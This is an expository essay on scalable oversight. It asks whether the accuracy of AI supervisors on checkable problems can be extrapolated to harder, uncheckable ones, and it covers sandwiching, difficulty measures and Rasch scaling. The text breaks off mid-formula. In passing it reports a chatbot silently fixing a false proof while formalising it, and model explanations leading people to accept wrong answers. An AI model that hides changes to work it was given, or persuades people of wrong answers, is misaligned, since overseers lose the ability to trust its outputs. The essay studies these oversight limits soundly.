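# Extrapolating the Quality of AI Supervision from Checkable Problems to Harder Ones

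## The inference from checkable to uncheckable problems

AI developers depend on judgements about whether a model's answer is right, or which of two answers is better. They train the model towards answers judged to be good, or use the judgements to decide whether they can trust it with a task. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make the judgements. The *supervisor* is whoever or whatever judges the answers: a person, a person with AI help, a reward model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) or another language model. The *solver* is the model whose answers the supervisor judges.

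The *ground truth* is the correct answer to a problem, established independently of the supervisor being tested. *Supervision quality* is how closely the supervisor's judgements, or the behaviour that training on them produces, match that answer. Measuring supervision quality therefore requires knowing the ground truth, which is easy for school arithmetic but very hard or impossible for a growing share of what people ask of AI models. In those cases, the only way to estimate supervision quality is to infer it from problems with known answers.

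### Why supervision has to reach past what people can check

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote that models can do harder and harder tasks as AI progresses, but the tasks that people can reliably evaluate do not get harder. He expected RLHF to start failing roughly when models can do tasks too hard for people to evaluate reliably. He gave the example of a model that writes an entire code base, when people already miss plenty of bugs in code written by other people.

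*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares two definitions of *scalable oversight*, the name for this problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) used the term to mean the effective use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. People lack time under the first definition and may also lack the ability under the second. *Comprehension Audits* also finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using proposed scalable oversight methods in production.

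Mathematics now has examples of both shortages. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that one of its models had written. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) reports that 719 remain published and that a computer has checked the main result in fewer than half of them. OpenAI also says that a model has proved the mathematical existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide what to do with it, and that they want to be sure it is correct before they release it. Five specialists may be able to check one proof this way, but not every answer in a training run.

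A wrong judgement could do far more harm in safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that carry out alignment research and then estimate whether the next model is safe to deploy. They argue that human judgement of such work has systematic flaws, and that people can't rely on the usual remedy of trial and error, because an over-optimistic estimate could lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

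### A boundary that moves

The *human-checkable boundary* is the level of difficulty beyond which people cannot reliably establish the ground truth with the time, expertise and tools they have, so it shifts when any of these change.

Time is the easiest limit to demonstrate. QuALITY is a multiple-choice reading test on stories of about 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes. The combined vote of four participants was right on 50% of the questions, against about 94% for a team of readers without a time limit. (The researchers excluded a fifth participant, apparently a gifted speed-reader, who scored 89% under the same limit.) Experts run short of time too. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used language models to help obtain a mathematical result about a machine-learning algorithm. Reviewing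 the argument took longer than producing it, mainly because the models' presentations had gaps and ambiguities. An expert can also spend a week checking one important answer but not each of a million routine ones, so the same problem can be checkable in an audit but not in training.

More time does not make up for missing expertise. GPQA is a set of four-option science questions written by specialists. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after an average of more than half an hour with unrestricted web access, where guessing would give 25%. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field scored 65%, or 74% after a correction for errors found later, so even the specialists were often wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, and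 at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) recounts that OpenAI changed its mind within a week of releasing the attempts, because of the official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

Tools can make many more problems checkable. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a theorem that passes needs no human referee for its truth, provided that the Lean statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The proof in the accompanying paper can still be wrong, so people have to check whether it matches the Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a false proof, which relied on the wrong factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for that argument in Lean. The chatbot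 corrected the factorisation without saying so, and Lean accepted the resulting proof even though the original argument was wrong. They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where one estimate in the paper is stronger than the nearest one in the Lean code. They do not claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean check does not show it is correct.

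Help from AI models is less dependable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and others in which a model's explanations led people to accept convincing wrong answers. In the user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), model-written explanations made people faster at checking answers against a document but worse at spotting the incorrect ones, and their confidence stayed high. People with such help may therefore believe they can check more problems than before when they can actually check fewer.

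The boundary between checkable and uncheckable problems is gradual. Problems range from those almost anyone can check to those nobody can, and in between it depends on who is checking, how long they have and what tools they use. The ground truth is also least reliable near the uncheckable end, where even specialists disagree or change their minds. This makes it harder to extrapolate a trend, because the measurements closest to the uncheckable problems rely on the least trustworthy reference answers.

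### Letting experts stand in for the truth

Some people can check answers that others can't, so researchers can study oversight on problems that only some people can check. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*, and Bowman and colleagues turned it into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and at the end the experts judge how well the participants did. With a more capable model, everyone might be in the participants' position, but with no experts to tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

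The first experiment simplified the design by using existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered 100 questions per condition from QuALITY, under the five-minute limit, and from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. They worked with a chat model first, and later answered different questions without it. Average accuracy was as follows.

| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY (5 minutes) |
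|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

*Oversight gain* is the improvement that a supervision method brings over a stated baseline. The baseline has to be stated because the gain depends on it, as the table shows. On MMLU, the gain from the chat model is 18 points over a person alone and about 10 points over the model alone. The results are encouraging about people and models working together, but the participants saw the correct answer after every question, which would be impossible on an uncheckable problem. Confidence was also a poor guide to correctness. When the participants' combined vote on an MMLU answer reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was right 81% of the time.

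Sandwiching works only for tasks with experts one can trust, as Leike noted in 2023. Bowkis and colleagues make the more general point that nobody can directly measure how well training carries over to a task without some way to evaluate performance on it. As a proxy, they recommend experiments in which experts check non-experts. For tasks beyond the best experts, the results of such experiments can only support an inference about how well training carries over.

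### Harder problems and stronger solvers

That inference involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how supervision quality changes as the problems get harder, with the supervisor and solver held fixed. The second is how it changes as the solver becomes more capable than the supervisor, with the problems held fixed. The two changes tend to occur together because people give their hardest problems to their strongest models, but they may affect supervision quality differently.

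*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of problem difficulty from that of solver strength. In the study, 15 language models answered problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and each model then judged the answers of all 15. A problem counted as harder the less often the models solved it. On harder problems, the judges accepted fewer of the correct answers, while their success at rejecting wrong ones showed no clear trend. When the solver was stronger, the judges caught far fewer of the wrong answers and accepted slightly more of the correct ones. A plausible explanation is that a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. The models were small or middling by present standards, so the sizes of the effects may not hold for stronger ones, but the experiment shows that we can't infer how judging changes with solver strength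 from how it changes with problem difficulty, or the reverse.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) addresses the capability gap alone, modeling the chance that oversight succeeds at a given task as a function of how far the solver's general capability exceeds the supervisor's. The inference discussed here starts with fixed models and harder problems, but the capability gap might also change as the problems get harder.

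### The argument in four premises

An invented data set illustrates the inference. A supervisor model judges whether each of a solver model's answers is right or wrong, so a coin toss would be correct 50% of the time. Both models stay the same throughout, but the problems differ in how long they take a skilled person.

| Time a skilled person needs | Correct verdicts (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 95% |
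| 4 minutes | 90% |
| 16 minutes | 85% |
| 64 minutes | 80% |

The target is problems that take 1,024 minutes (about two working days) or more, whose answers nobody can check. The supervisor's accuracy falls by five percentage points each time the problems get four times longer. Going from 64 minutes to 1,024 takes two more such steps, so the forecast at 1,024 minutes would be 70%. Because that is well above the 50% expected from guessing, a developer might be tempted to train on the supervisor's verdicts.

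That forecast needs four premises.

1. *Difficulty can be measured on one scale on both sides of the boundary.* This could fail because researchers get the figure of 64 minutes by timing people who reach a correct answer, and at 1,024 minutes nobody can confirm that anyone has, so the target's place on the *difficulty axis* (the scale that orders problems from easy to hard) is itself a guess.

2. *The quantity measured is the one that matters beyond the boundary.* This could fail because the share of correct verdicts counts every error alike, whereas on the target problems the damage may come almost entirely from wrong answers that the supervisor accepts.

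3. *The observed points fix the form of the trend.* This could fail because many curves pass close to the same four points and separate afterwards, and the straight line itself cannot continue for ever, since it falls to the level of a coin toss at about 262,000 minutes and would then go below it.

4. *Nothing relevant changes between the last checked level and the target.* This could fail because two-day problems may demand something that one-hour problems never did, such as keeping track of a long chain of dependent steps, or because people will bring in a stronger solver for them.

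If the premise is false, the 70% forecast could still be right, but the reason for believing it would be gone. This is harder to notice because there will never be a result at 1,024 minutes to check the forecast against.

Some of the weak points show up even on problems with known answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for eliciting true answers from a model using labels for easy problems only, or no labels. They argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are, because truth is the most conspicuous feature of the examples, right and wrong examples come in equal numbers, and every question has a definite answer. They built data sets that lacked these properties, and no method did reliably well on them. One test kept the same mathematics problems and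 only added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. The experiments used fairly small models, and most of the methods read the models' internal activations, unlike a supervisor that writes out a verdict. The results still bear on the second and fourth premises, because they suggest that a score on a convenient test set may not measure what matters on real tasks, and that performance can fall because of a change unrelated to difficulty.

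The first premise needs to be examined before the rest, because the shape of a trend depends on where each problem falls on the scale of difficulty. The minutes of skilled work a problem takes are only one way to measure its difficulty.

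## What makes a problem hard, and for whom

Difficulty has no natural unit, and people mean several things by it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives five reasons for calling a problem hard. Solving it may require special training or take a long time. People may be unsure of their own solutions, or equally qualified people may disagree about the answer while agreeing that there is one. Or experts may know a reliable method that is expensive to carry out, such as a scientific experiment. A problem can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. Adding up a thousand long numbers by hand takes hours but no special training, whereas a specialist may recognise at a glance a rare disease that a non-specialist would not identify in a week.

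### How researchers measure difficulty

The oldest measures are human ratings and school grades. ARC, a set of US school science questions, gives a grade from 3 to 8 for many of them. Hase and colleagues also used expert ratings of the ARC questions, on a scale of 1 to 3, and ratings of the kind of thinking each question requires, on a scale from 1 (remembering a fact) to 5 (evaluating). Such ratings are coarse. The only grades available for the school and university science questions in MMLU were "high school" and "college".

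Human solving time gives a finer scale. METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI models, uses it for a suite of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. METR recruits software engineers, usually gets about four attempts at each task, and keeps the attempts that an automatic scorer passes. The task's length is the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times are probably too long, because the engineers know much less about the background of a task than someone doing similar work in their own job. Discarding failed attempts probably shortens the estimates for the hardest tasks, since the people who would have needed longest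 often fail.

Other measures count features of the problem or its solution, such as the words in the question, the characters in the answer or the steps in a worked solution. In GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, Hase and colleagues treated problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. For puzzles, the feature is often size, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. Researchers can make the numbers as long as they like and still use a program to compute the right answer.

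The last family of measures uses the performance of AI models. One is the *pass rate*, the share of attempts that are correct. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over 64 attempts by each of their models. In one of their hardest problems, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of five different colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which share a colour, and the bags match only if he picks one of those two, so the answer is 1/3. The average pass rate on this problem was 7.5%.

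Hase and colleagues used a measure based on *loss*, which is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. They trained several small models on 5 to 900 examples and averaged the probabilities these models gave to each correct answer. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of answerers together from a table of right and wrong answers. The answerers were more than 4,000 language models for each data set, taken from a public leaderboard. The difficulty scores also worked for newer models not used in the estimate, whose accuracy fell steadily from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

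### Solving a problem and checking an answer

All of these measures concern how hard a problem is to solve, but the human-checkable boundary depends on how hard its answers are to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can be practically impossible, yet anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Checking can also take longer than solving, as with the AdaBoost result that took longer to review than to produce. A scale based on solving time could therefore place a problem well within the boundary when its answers are nearly uncheckable, or far beyond it when they are easy to check.

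A supervisor that checks an answer by working out its own can't reliably check problems it can't solve. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct solution to the problem about the balls because it had calculated a different probability, 1/5.

A supervisor can also look for flaws in a solution. Another problem asks how likely two people are to get an even sum if each picks one of the first six primes at random. One model correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime gives an odd sum, then counted those cases as even and concluded that the probability was 100%. A supervisor can reject this solution without knowing that the right answer is 13/18, because the solution contradicts itself. A wrong solution to the same problem without such an obvious slip would be harder to reject. How hard it is to check an answer therefore depends on the answer as well as the problem, and a single difficulty score for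 the problem leaves this out.

### How far the measures agree

If the measures put problems in roughly the same order, it would matter little which of them a researcher chose. Hase and colleagues tested this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two measures give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlations among their seven measures were "fairly low". Each measure still captured something, because the accuracy of Llama-2-70b, an open language model from 2023, fell on the harder problems by almost every measure. (The exception was answer length on MMLU.)

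Kordi and colleagues compared human measures with the IRT difficulty they estimated from models. The table shows their two highest correlations and several of the lowest.

| Data set | Human measure | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | Answer length | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| MATH | Reasoning steps | −0.08 |
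| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Answer length | −0.13 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Answer length | −0.14 |
| GPQA-Extended (specialist science) | Answer length | −0.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (college-level exam questions) | Answer length | −0.28 |

The two results for reasoning steps are the most worrying for extrapolation. The number of steps is a fair guide to difficulty in school mathematics but is useless in competition mathematics. Someone who had checked this measure only on GSM8K would have had good reason to trust it, but it would have failed on the next harder set of problems in the same subject.

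Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what is hard for people. Counting, for example, is easy for people but can be hard for models. That conclusion is plausible, but the low correlations may overstate the difference. Each data set covers a fairly narrow range of difficulty, and two measures that both rate university questions as harder than primary school questions can still rank similar questions differently. The leaderboard also includes many variants of the same few models, so thousands of entries give much less independent evidence than thousands of students would.

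Human time and difficulty for AI agree better on METR's tasks, which cover a much wider range. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times. Human time was a good guide over the whole range, but between 2 and 30 minutes the curve they fitted was nearly flat, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for the models than one that took people a few minutes. Human time can therefore be a poor guide to which of two tasks is harder for AI when the tasks are close together, even if it works well over a wide range. The tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, and the relation could be different in other kinds of work.

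*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same cases are hard for human and model judges. It used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, which eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen fairly small language models rated the same summaries. For each group of judges, the study fitted a statistical model that allowed for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each judge and the strictness of ratings on each of the four criteria. A case counted as hard when the actual ratings were still far from the statistical model's predictions.

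People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which cases were hard to rate. The correlation for hardness was 0.09 when each case was one summary rated for one quality, such as consistency or coherence. Restricting the comparison to the three human experts and the larger models raised the correlation for which summaries were good to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09. The models' ratings were more often erratic for consistency, where 75% of cases were hard for them and 51% were hard for people. Coherence was more often hard for people, at 57% of cases against 35% for the models.

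Cong and colleagues measure how erratic the ratings of a case are. They caution that this is not the case's intrinsic difficulty, since a case would look easy if all the judges made the same mistake. Still, their result suggests that a scale built from human difficulty could mispredict the quality of a model supervisor. The supervisor could agree well with people on average and still fail on cases that the scale puts at the easy end.

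### Measuring difficulty without the answer

Extrapolating requires knowing how difficult the target problems are, but most of the measures above are unavailable for problems whose answers nobody can check.

| Measure | What it requires | Can one get it for an uncheckable problem? |
|---|---|---|
| School grade or expert rating | Someone who knows the field | Only as an opinion that nobody can test |
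| Human solving time | People who have demonstrably solved it | No, only an estimate |
| Question length, puzzle size | The problem itself | Yes |
| Answer length, reasoning steps | A correct solution | No |
| Loss | The correct answer | No |
| Pass rate, IRT difficulty | Many answers marked right or wrong | No |
| Agreement among a model's answers | A model that can attempt the problem | Yes |
| Difficulty predicted from the text | A person or model to make the prediction | Yes |

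The two human measures that did best in the comparison by Kordi and colleagues were answer length and reasoning steps, and calculating either requires a correct solution. One could count the steps in a model's attempted solution instead, but a wrong solution may be much shorter or longer than the right one.

Some of the model-based measures stop working even before the boundary. Hase and colleagues left their loss measure out of the comparison for GSM8K because the small models were so bad at those problems that their losses meant little. Pass rates have a similar limit, because every problem that none of the models ever solves has a pass rate of zero, even if some of these problems are much harder than others.

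Question length and puzzle size can be measured at any difficulty, but only problems with known answers show how they relate to difficulty. The results for reasoning steps show that such a relationship can hold in one set of mathematics problems and be absent in another.

Zhou and colleagues tested a way of estimating difficulty that needs no correct answers. It rests on the idea that a model gives less consistent answers to harder problems. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer each problem eight times and counted how often each final answer appeared. If $p_j$ is the share of the $K$ attempts that gave answer $j$, the estimated difficulty is

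$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log K}.$$

The numerator is the entropy of the answers, which measures how spread out they are, and the denominator is the largest value that entropy can take. The result is 0 when all eight answers are the same and 1 when all eight are different. If one answer appears five times, another twice and a third once, the result is about 0.43. Zhou and colleagues repeated two of their main analyses with this estimate in place of the pass rate and found the same trends.

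That is good evidence that the estimate can sort checkable problems into easier and harder groups. It is weaker evidence about uncheckable ones, because the estimate measures whether a model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer all eight times, the problem gets a difficulty of 0. The score also can't go above 1, which a problem gets when all eight answers differ, so a problem that would take an expert two days and one that would take two years could both score 1.

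The form of the answer also affects the score. With eight attempts, a question with four options can't score above 0.67, and a yes-or-no question can't score above 0.33, however hard they are. For a proof or a computer program, it isn't clear when two answers count as the same. More attempts and a stronger model could raise the ceiling, but they wouldn't solve the problem of shared mistakes.

One can also ask a model directly how hard a problem is. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, tried this with 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a college admission test of reading and writing, each labelled easy, medium or hard. They scored how well the predictions agreed with the labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, with a larger penalty for confusing easy with hard than for confusing neighbouring levels. The best language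 model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.58, while ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled questions, reached 0.63. All the language models did badly on the hard questions.

The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 when both ran on their default settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that as models become more capable, they may treat most questions as easy. If they are right, stronger models could become worse at telling how hard a problem is for people. Having models take the test in place of students is not a clear solution either. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that estimated difficulty from 65 language models' answers to test questions. Those estimates had a correlation of only 0.35 with the same questions' IRT difficulty.

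Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, found a larger bias in programming. They asked GPT-4o to label 1,825 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, as easy, medium or hard. It matched the website's labels 38% of the time, compared with 86% for a conventional statistical model, and it called 83% of the hard problems easy. When they asked GPT-4o to write new hard problems and later had it label them, it called 384 out of 385 medium.

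The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, because the researchers removed numerical details from its version of the problems, such as the largest input a program has to handle, but let the statistical model use them. The statistical model could also use acceptance rates (the share of submitted solutions that pass the website's tests), which were among its most useful clues. Nobody could calculate an acceptance rate for a problem whose solutions can't be checked, so the 86% does not show how well such a method would do on uncheckable problems.

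Both studies found errors that would make a forecast too optimistic. In the invented example from the previous section, a model that rated the 1,024-minute problems as if they took 64 minutes would raise the forecast from 70% to 80%, even if the straight line were exactly right.

### The long end of METR's scale

Measurements of human solving time are scarce for long tasks, where extrapolation needs them most. Solving time may still look like the safest choice because hours are easy to understand and everyone measures them the same way. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that METR's original suite covered tasks from one second to 16 hours. The example's target of 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, is just beyond that range.

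METR (2026) described a larger version with the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all the tasks, or about 66, use an expert's estimate because METR couldn't get a valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded. Together, these figures mean that roughly a fifth of the tasks under eight hours have estimated times, compared with more than four-fifths of the longer ones.

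For the longest tasks, then, the scale consists largely of expert ratings expressed in hours. The experts' estimates may be accurate, but five measured tasks are too few to show whether they are consistently too high or too low. Such a bias would shift most of the longest tasks in the same direction, and adding more tasks with estimated times would not reveal it.

METR has since extended the suite for an evaluation that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some of the new tasks are estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original suite, and others are open-ended. In one open-ended task, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's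 staff judged none of the results useful.

The open-ended tasks are closer to the work that people find hard to supervise, but it is harder to say how long they take. A programming task with an automatic scorer ends when the program passes. A person designing an evaluation is finished when other people consider it good enough, so the time depends on how demanding those people are and whether they judge it correctly.

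## Why the choice of difficulty scale changes the forecast

Equal differences in solving time needn't be equal differences in difficulty. An extra hour may add a lot of difficulty to a one-minute problem and almost none to a problem that already takes a week. This affects the forecast because extrapolation continues a trend from the last checked problems to the target, and the scale determines how far apart they are.

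### Rankings and equal steps

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning. An *ordinal scale* gives only a ranking, so any new numbers will do if they keep the same order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an *interval scale*, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing everywhere. One can multiply all the values by a positive number and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but one can't square them or take logarithms. A *ratio scale*, such as duration, also has a true zero.

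School grades and expert ratings of difficulty are ordinal. Minutes form a ratio scale for time, but when they stand in for difficulty, we can usually claim only that problems that take longer tend to be harder. Stevens's test is that a scale isn't an interval scale if it still serves its purpose after its values are squared. Squaring the minutes doesn't change how they rank problems, so minutes used only to rank difficulty aren't an interval scale of it.

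Changing the difficulty scale can change the shape of a trend even when the order of difficulty stays the same. Only the trend's direction is sure to be preserved. Stretching the axis where accuracy falls fast and compressing it where accuracy falls slowly will straighten any steadily falling curve, and similar changes can bend a straight one. Whether a trend is linear therefore depends on the scale as well as the curve. In practice, the same is true of whether it is smooth, because when accuracy is measured at only a few difficulty levels, a sudden drop between two of them becomes a gentle slope on a scale that places them far apart.

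### One data set, four forecasts

In the invented data from the first section, a supervisor's accuracy falls by five percentage points each time the solving time quadruples, from 95% at one minute to 80% at 64 minutes. The results lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of solving time, and extending that line gave the forecast of 70% at 1,024 minutes.

When plotted against minutes, the results form a curve that gets flatter. The last drop was five percentage points, between 16 and 64 minutes. The target is another 960 minutes away, 20 times the length of that interval, so a straight line through the last two results falls by a further 100 percentage points and reaches −20%, which is impossible. The table repeats the calculation for two more scales, the square root of the minutes and the speed at which a skilled person works (problems per hour, where slower means harder).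 Each row uses a straight line through the results at 16 and 64 minutes.

| Difficulty scale | Estimate at 32 minutes | Forecast at 1,024 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 83.3% | −20% |
| Square root of minutes | 82.9% | 50% |
| Logarithm of minutes | 82.5% | 70% |
| Problems per hour | 81.7% | 78.4% |

All four scales put the problems in the same order. Their forecasts differ by less than two points at 32 minutes, which lies between two measurements. At 1,024 minutes, the forecasts range from an impossible value, through chance level, to almost no decline. Researchers could use any of these scales within the checked range for years without finding out that it extrapolates badly.

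The −20% rules out a straight line when difficulty is measured in minutes, but minutes could still work as the scale, since a flattening curve could fit the same points. Choosing a curve for a given scale is a separate problem.

### What could favour one scale

The logarithm is attractive because it is the only one of these four scales that puts all the measured points on one line. Statisticians have long rescaled data to get a straight line. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, defend the practice against Stevens's rules about which calculations each type of scale permits. They argue mainly that forbidding calculations on these grounds doesn't work, since the forbidden ones have produced meaningful and useful results in many fields.

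Past experience is a good argument for using the logarithm between 1 and 64 minutes, where anyone can compare the estimates with new measurements. It is a much weaker argument at 1,024 minutes, because nobody has seen how such forecasts turn out on uncheckable problems.

A straight trend is also easy to produce, so it is weak evidence for a scale. If difficulty is defined as the supervisor's error rate on similar problems, the trend is perfectly straight by definition, but the scale is useless for forecasting because placing the target on it requires the number being forecast. Another scale could match the logarithm up to 64 minutes and then count each further quadrupling as two steps instead of one. The four measured points would lie on the same line, but the forecast would be 60% instead of 70%. No measurement at 64 minutes or below can distinguish this scale from the ordinary logarithm.

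Better reasons for choosing a scale have to come from outside the trend. One could come from a theory of how the supervisor makes mistakes. If the supervisor reads a solution line by line and is equally likely to slip on each line, the number of lines is a more natural unit than its logarithm. Another measure of difficulty can also be evidence for or against a scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. This counts against the logarithm, because that range covers almost two quadruplings, so equal steps in the logarithm of human time don't seem to be equal steps in difficulty for the models.

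### Why there is no eleventh decile

Some studies divide questions into equal-sized groups by difficulty instead of using a unit. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty separately for each data set and sorted its questions into deciles. This suited their purpose of training models on one part of a data set and testing them on the others, but deciles are a poor basis for extrapolation.

A decile ranks a question's difficulty only relative to the rest of its data set. The hardest tenth of a set of school mathematics problems may be easier than the easiest tenth of a set of competition problems. Doubling a data set by adding only harder questions would move the questions in the original tenth decile to the fifth without making them any easier.

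The steps between deciles are usually unequal too. If difficulty follows a bell curve, average difficulty rises nearly three times as much from the ninth decile to the tenth as from the fifth to the sixth. The scale also doesn't define how to extend the trend past the tenth decile, which already contains the hardest questions. Even if we know that accuracy falls by four points per decile, we can't forecast accuracy on an uncheckable problem, because the deciles don't show whether it is the equivalent of one step beyond the tenth or fifty.

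### The Rasch model

The difficulty estimates from which Kordi and colleagues made their bins do have units. They come from the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory, which gives each answerer one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}.$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. An answerer with ability 2 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 1 and a 12% chance on one of difficulty 4.

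In the Rasch model, each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by about 2.7, whatever the answerer's ability. Going from difficulty 1 to difficulty 4 therefore divides the odds by about 20. The chance of being right falls from 73% to 12% for the answerer with ability 2, and from 27% to 1.8% for one with ability 0. The percentages fall by very different amounts, but the odds fall by the same factor. This is the basis for the claim that Rasch difficulty is an interval scale.

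The theory of *additive conjoint measurement*, which Luce and Tukey published in 1964, gives that claim a firmer foundation. It concerns outcomes that depend on two things, as the chance of a correct answer depends on ability and difficulty. Even if one can only rank the outcomes, a ranking that meets certain conditions allows one to rescale them so that each is the sum of a contribution from the answerer and a contribution from the question, with both contributions on interval scales. Perline, Wright and Wainer show in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* that the Rasch model has this form, because the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer is ability minus difficulty.

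One condition is that a more able answerer must do better on every question. Another, *double cancellation*, involves any three answerers $a, b, c$ and any three questions $x, y, z$. Writing $p(a,x)$ for the chance that $a$ answers $x$ correctly, it requires that

$$\text{if } p(a,y) \ge p(b,x) \text{ and } p(b,z) \ge p(c,y), \text{ then } p(a,z) \ge p(c,x).$$

If the outcomes are sums, this must be true, because adding the two inequalities cancels the contributions of $b$ and $y$. A table that breaks the rule can't be additive on any scale, but satisfying these conditions doesn't guarantee that a table is additive.

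### When the Rasch units can be trusted

Researchers dispute how much this proves about real tests. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* makes the strong claim that the Rasch model is necessary and sufficient for turning ordinal counts into linear measures, with statistical tests of fit to detect problems. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) is more cautious, arguing that fitting the model to data does not automatically produce a conjoint scale, though it could in principle. One can calculate Rasch difficulties from almost any table of right and wrong answers, even one that the model describes badly.

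A difficulty scale can fit the data well overall and still lack what extrapolation to harder problems needs, which is units that stay the same from one level to another. Perline and colleagues found this when they fitted a Rasch model to nine yes-or-no items about 490 released prisoners, such as whether the person had recently been in work. They treated "ability" as the ability to complete parole without a violation. The overall fit was good, and the Rasch estimates correlated at 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items with those from a program that searched for whatever rescaling made the table most nearly additive. But for six of the nine items, the estimated difficulty changed with the ability of the group, which violates the model.

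Even a perfect fit leaves a choice. Luce and Narens (1983) note that classical physics conventionally represents such structures as products, and that taking logarithms to turn the products into sums is equally satisfactory. The Rasch model can be rewritten in the same way. If $A = e^{\text{ability}}$ and $D = e^{\text{difficulty}}$, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{A}{A + D},$$

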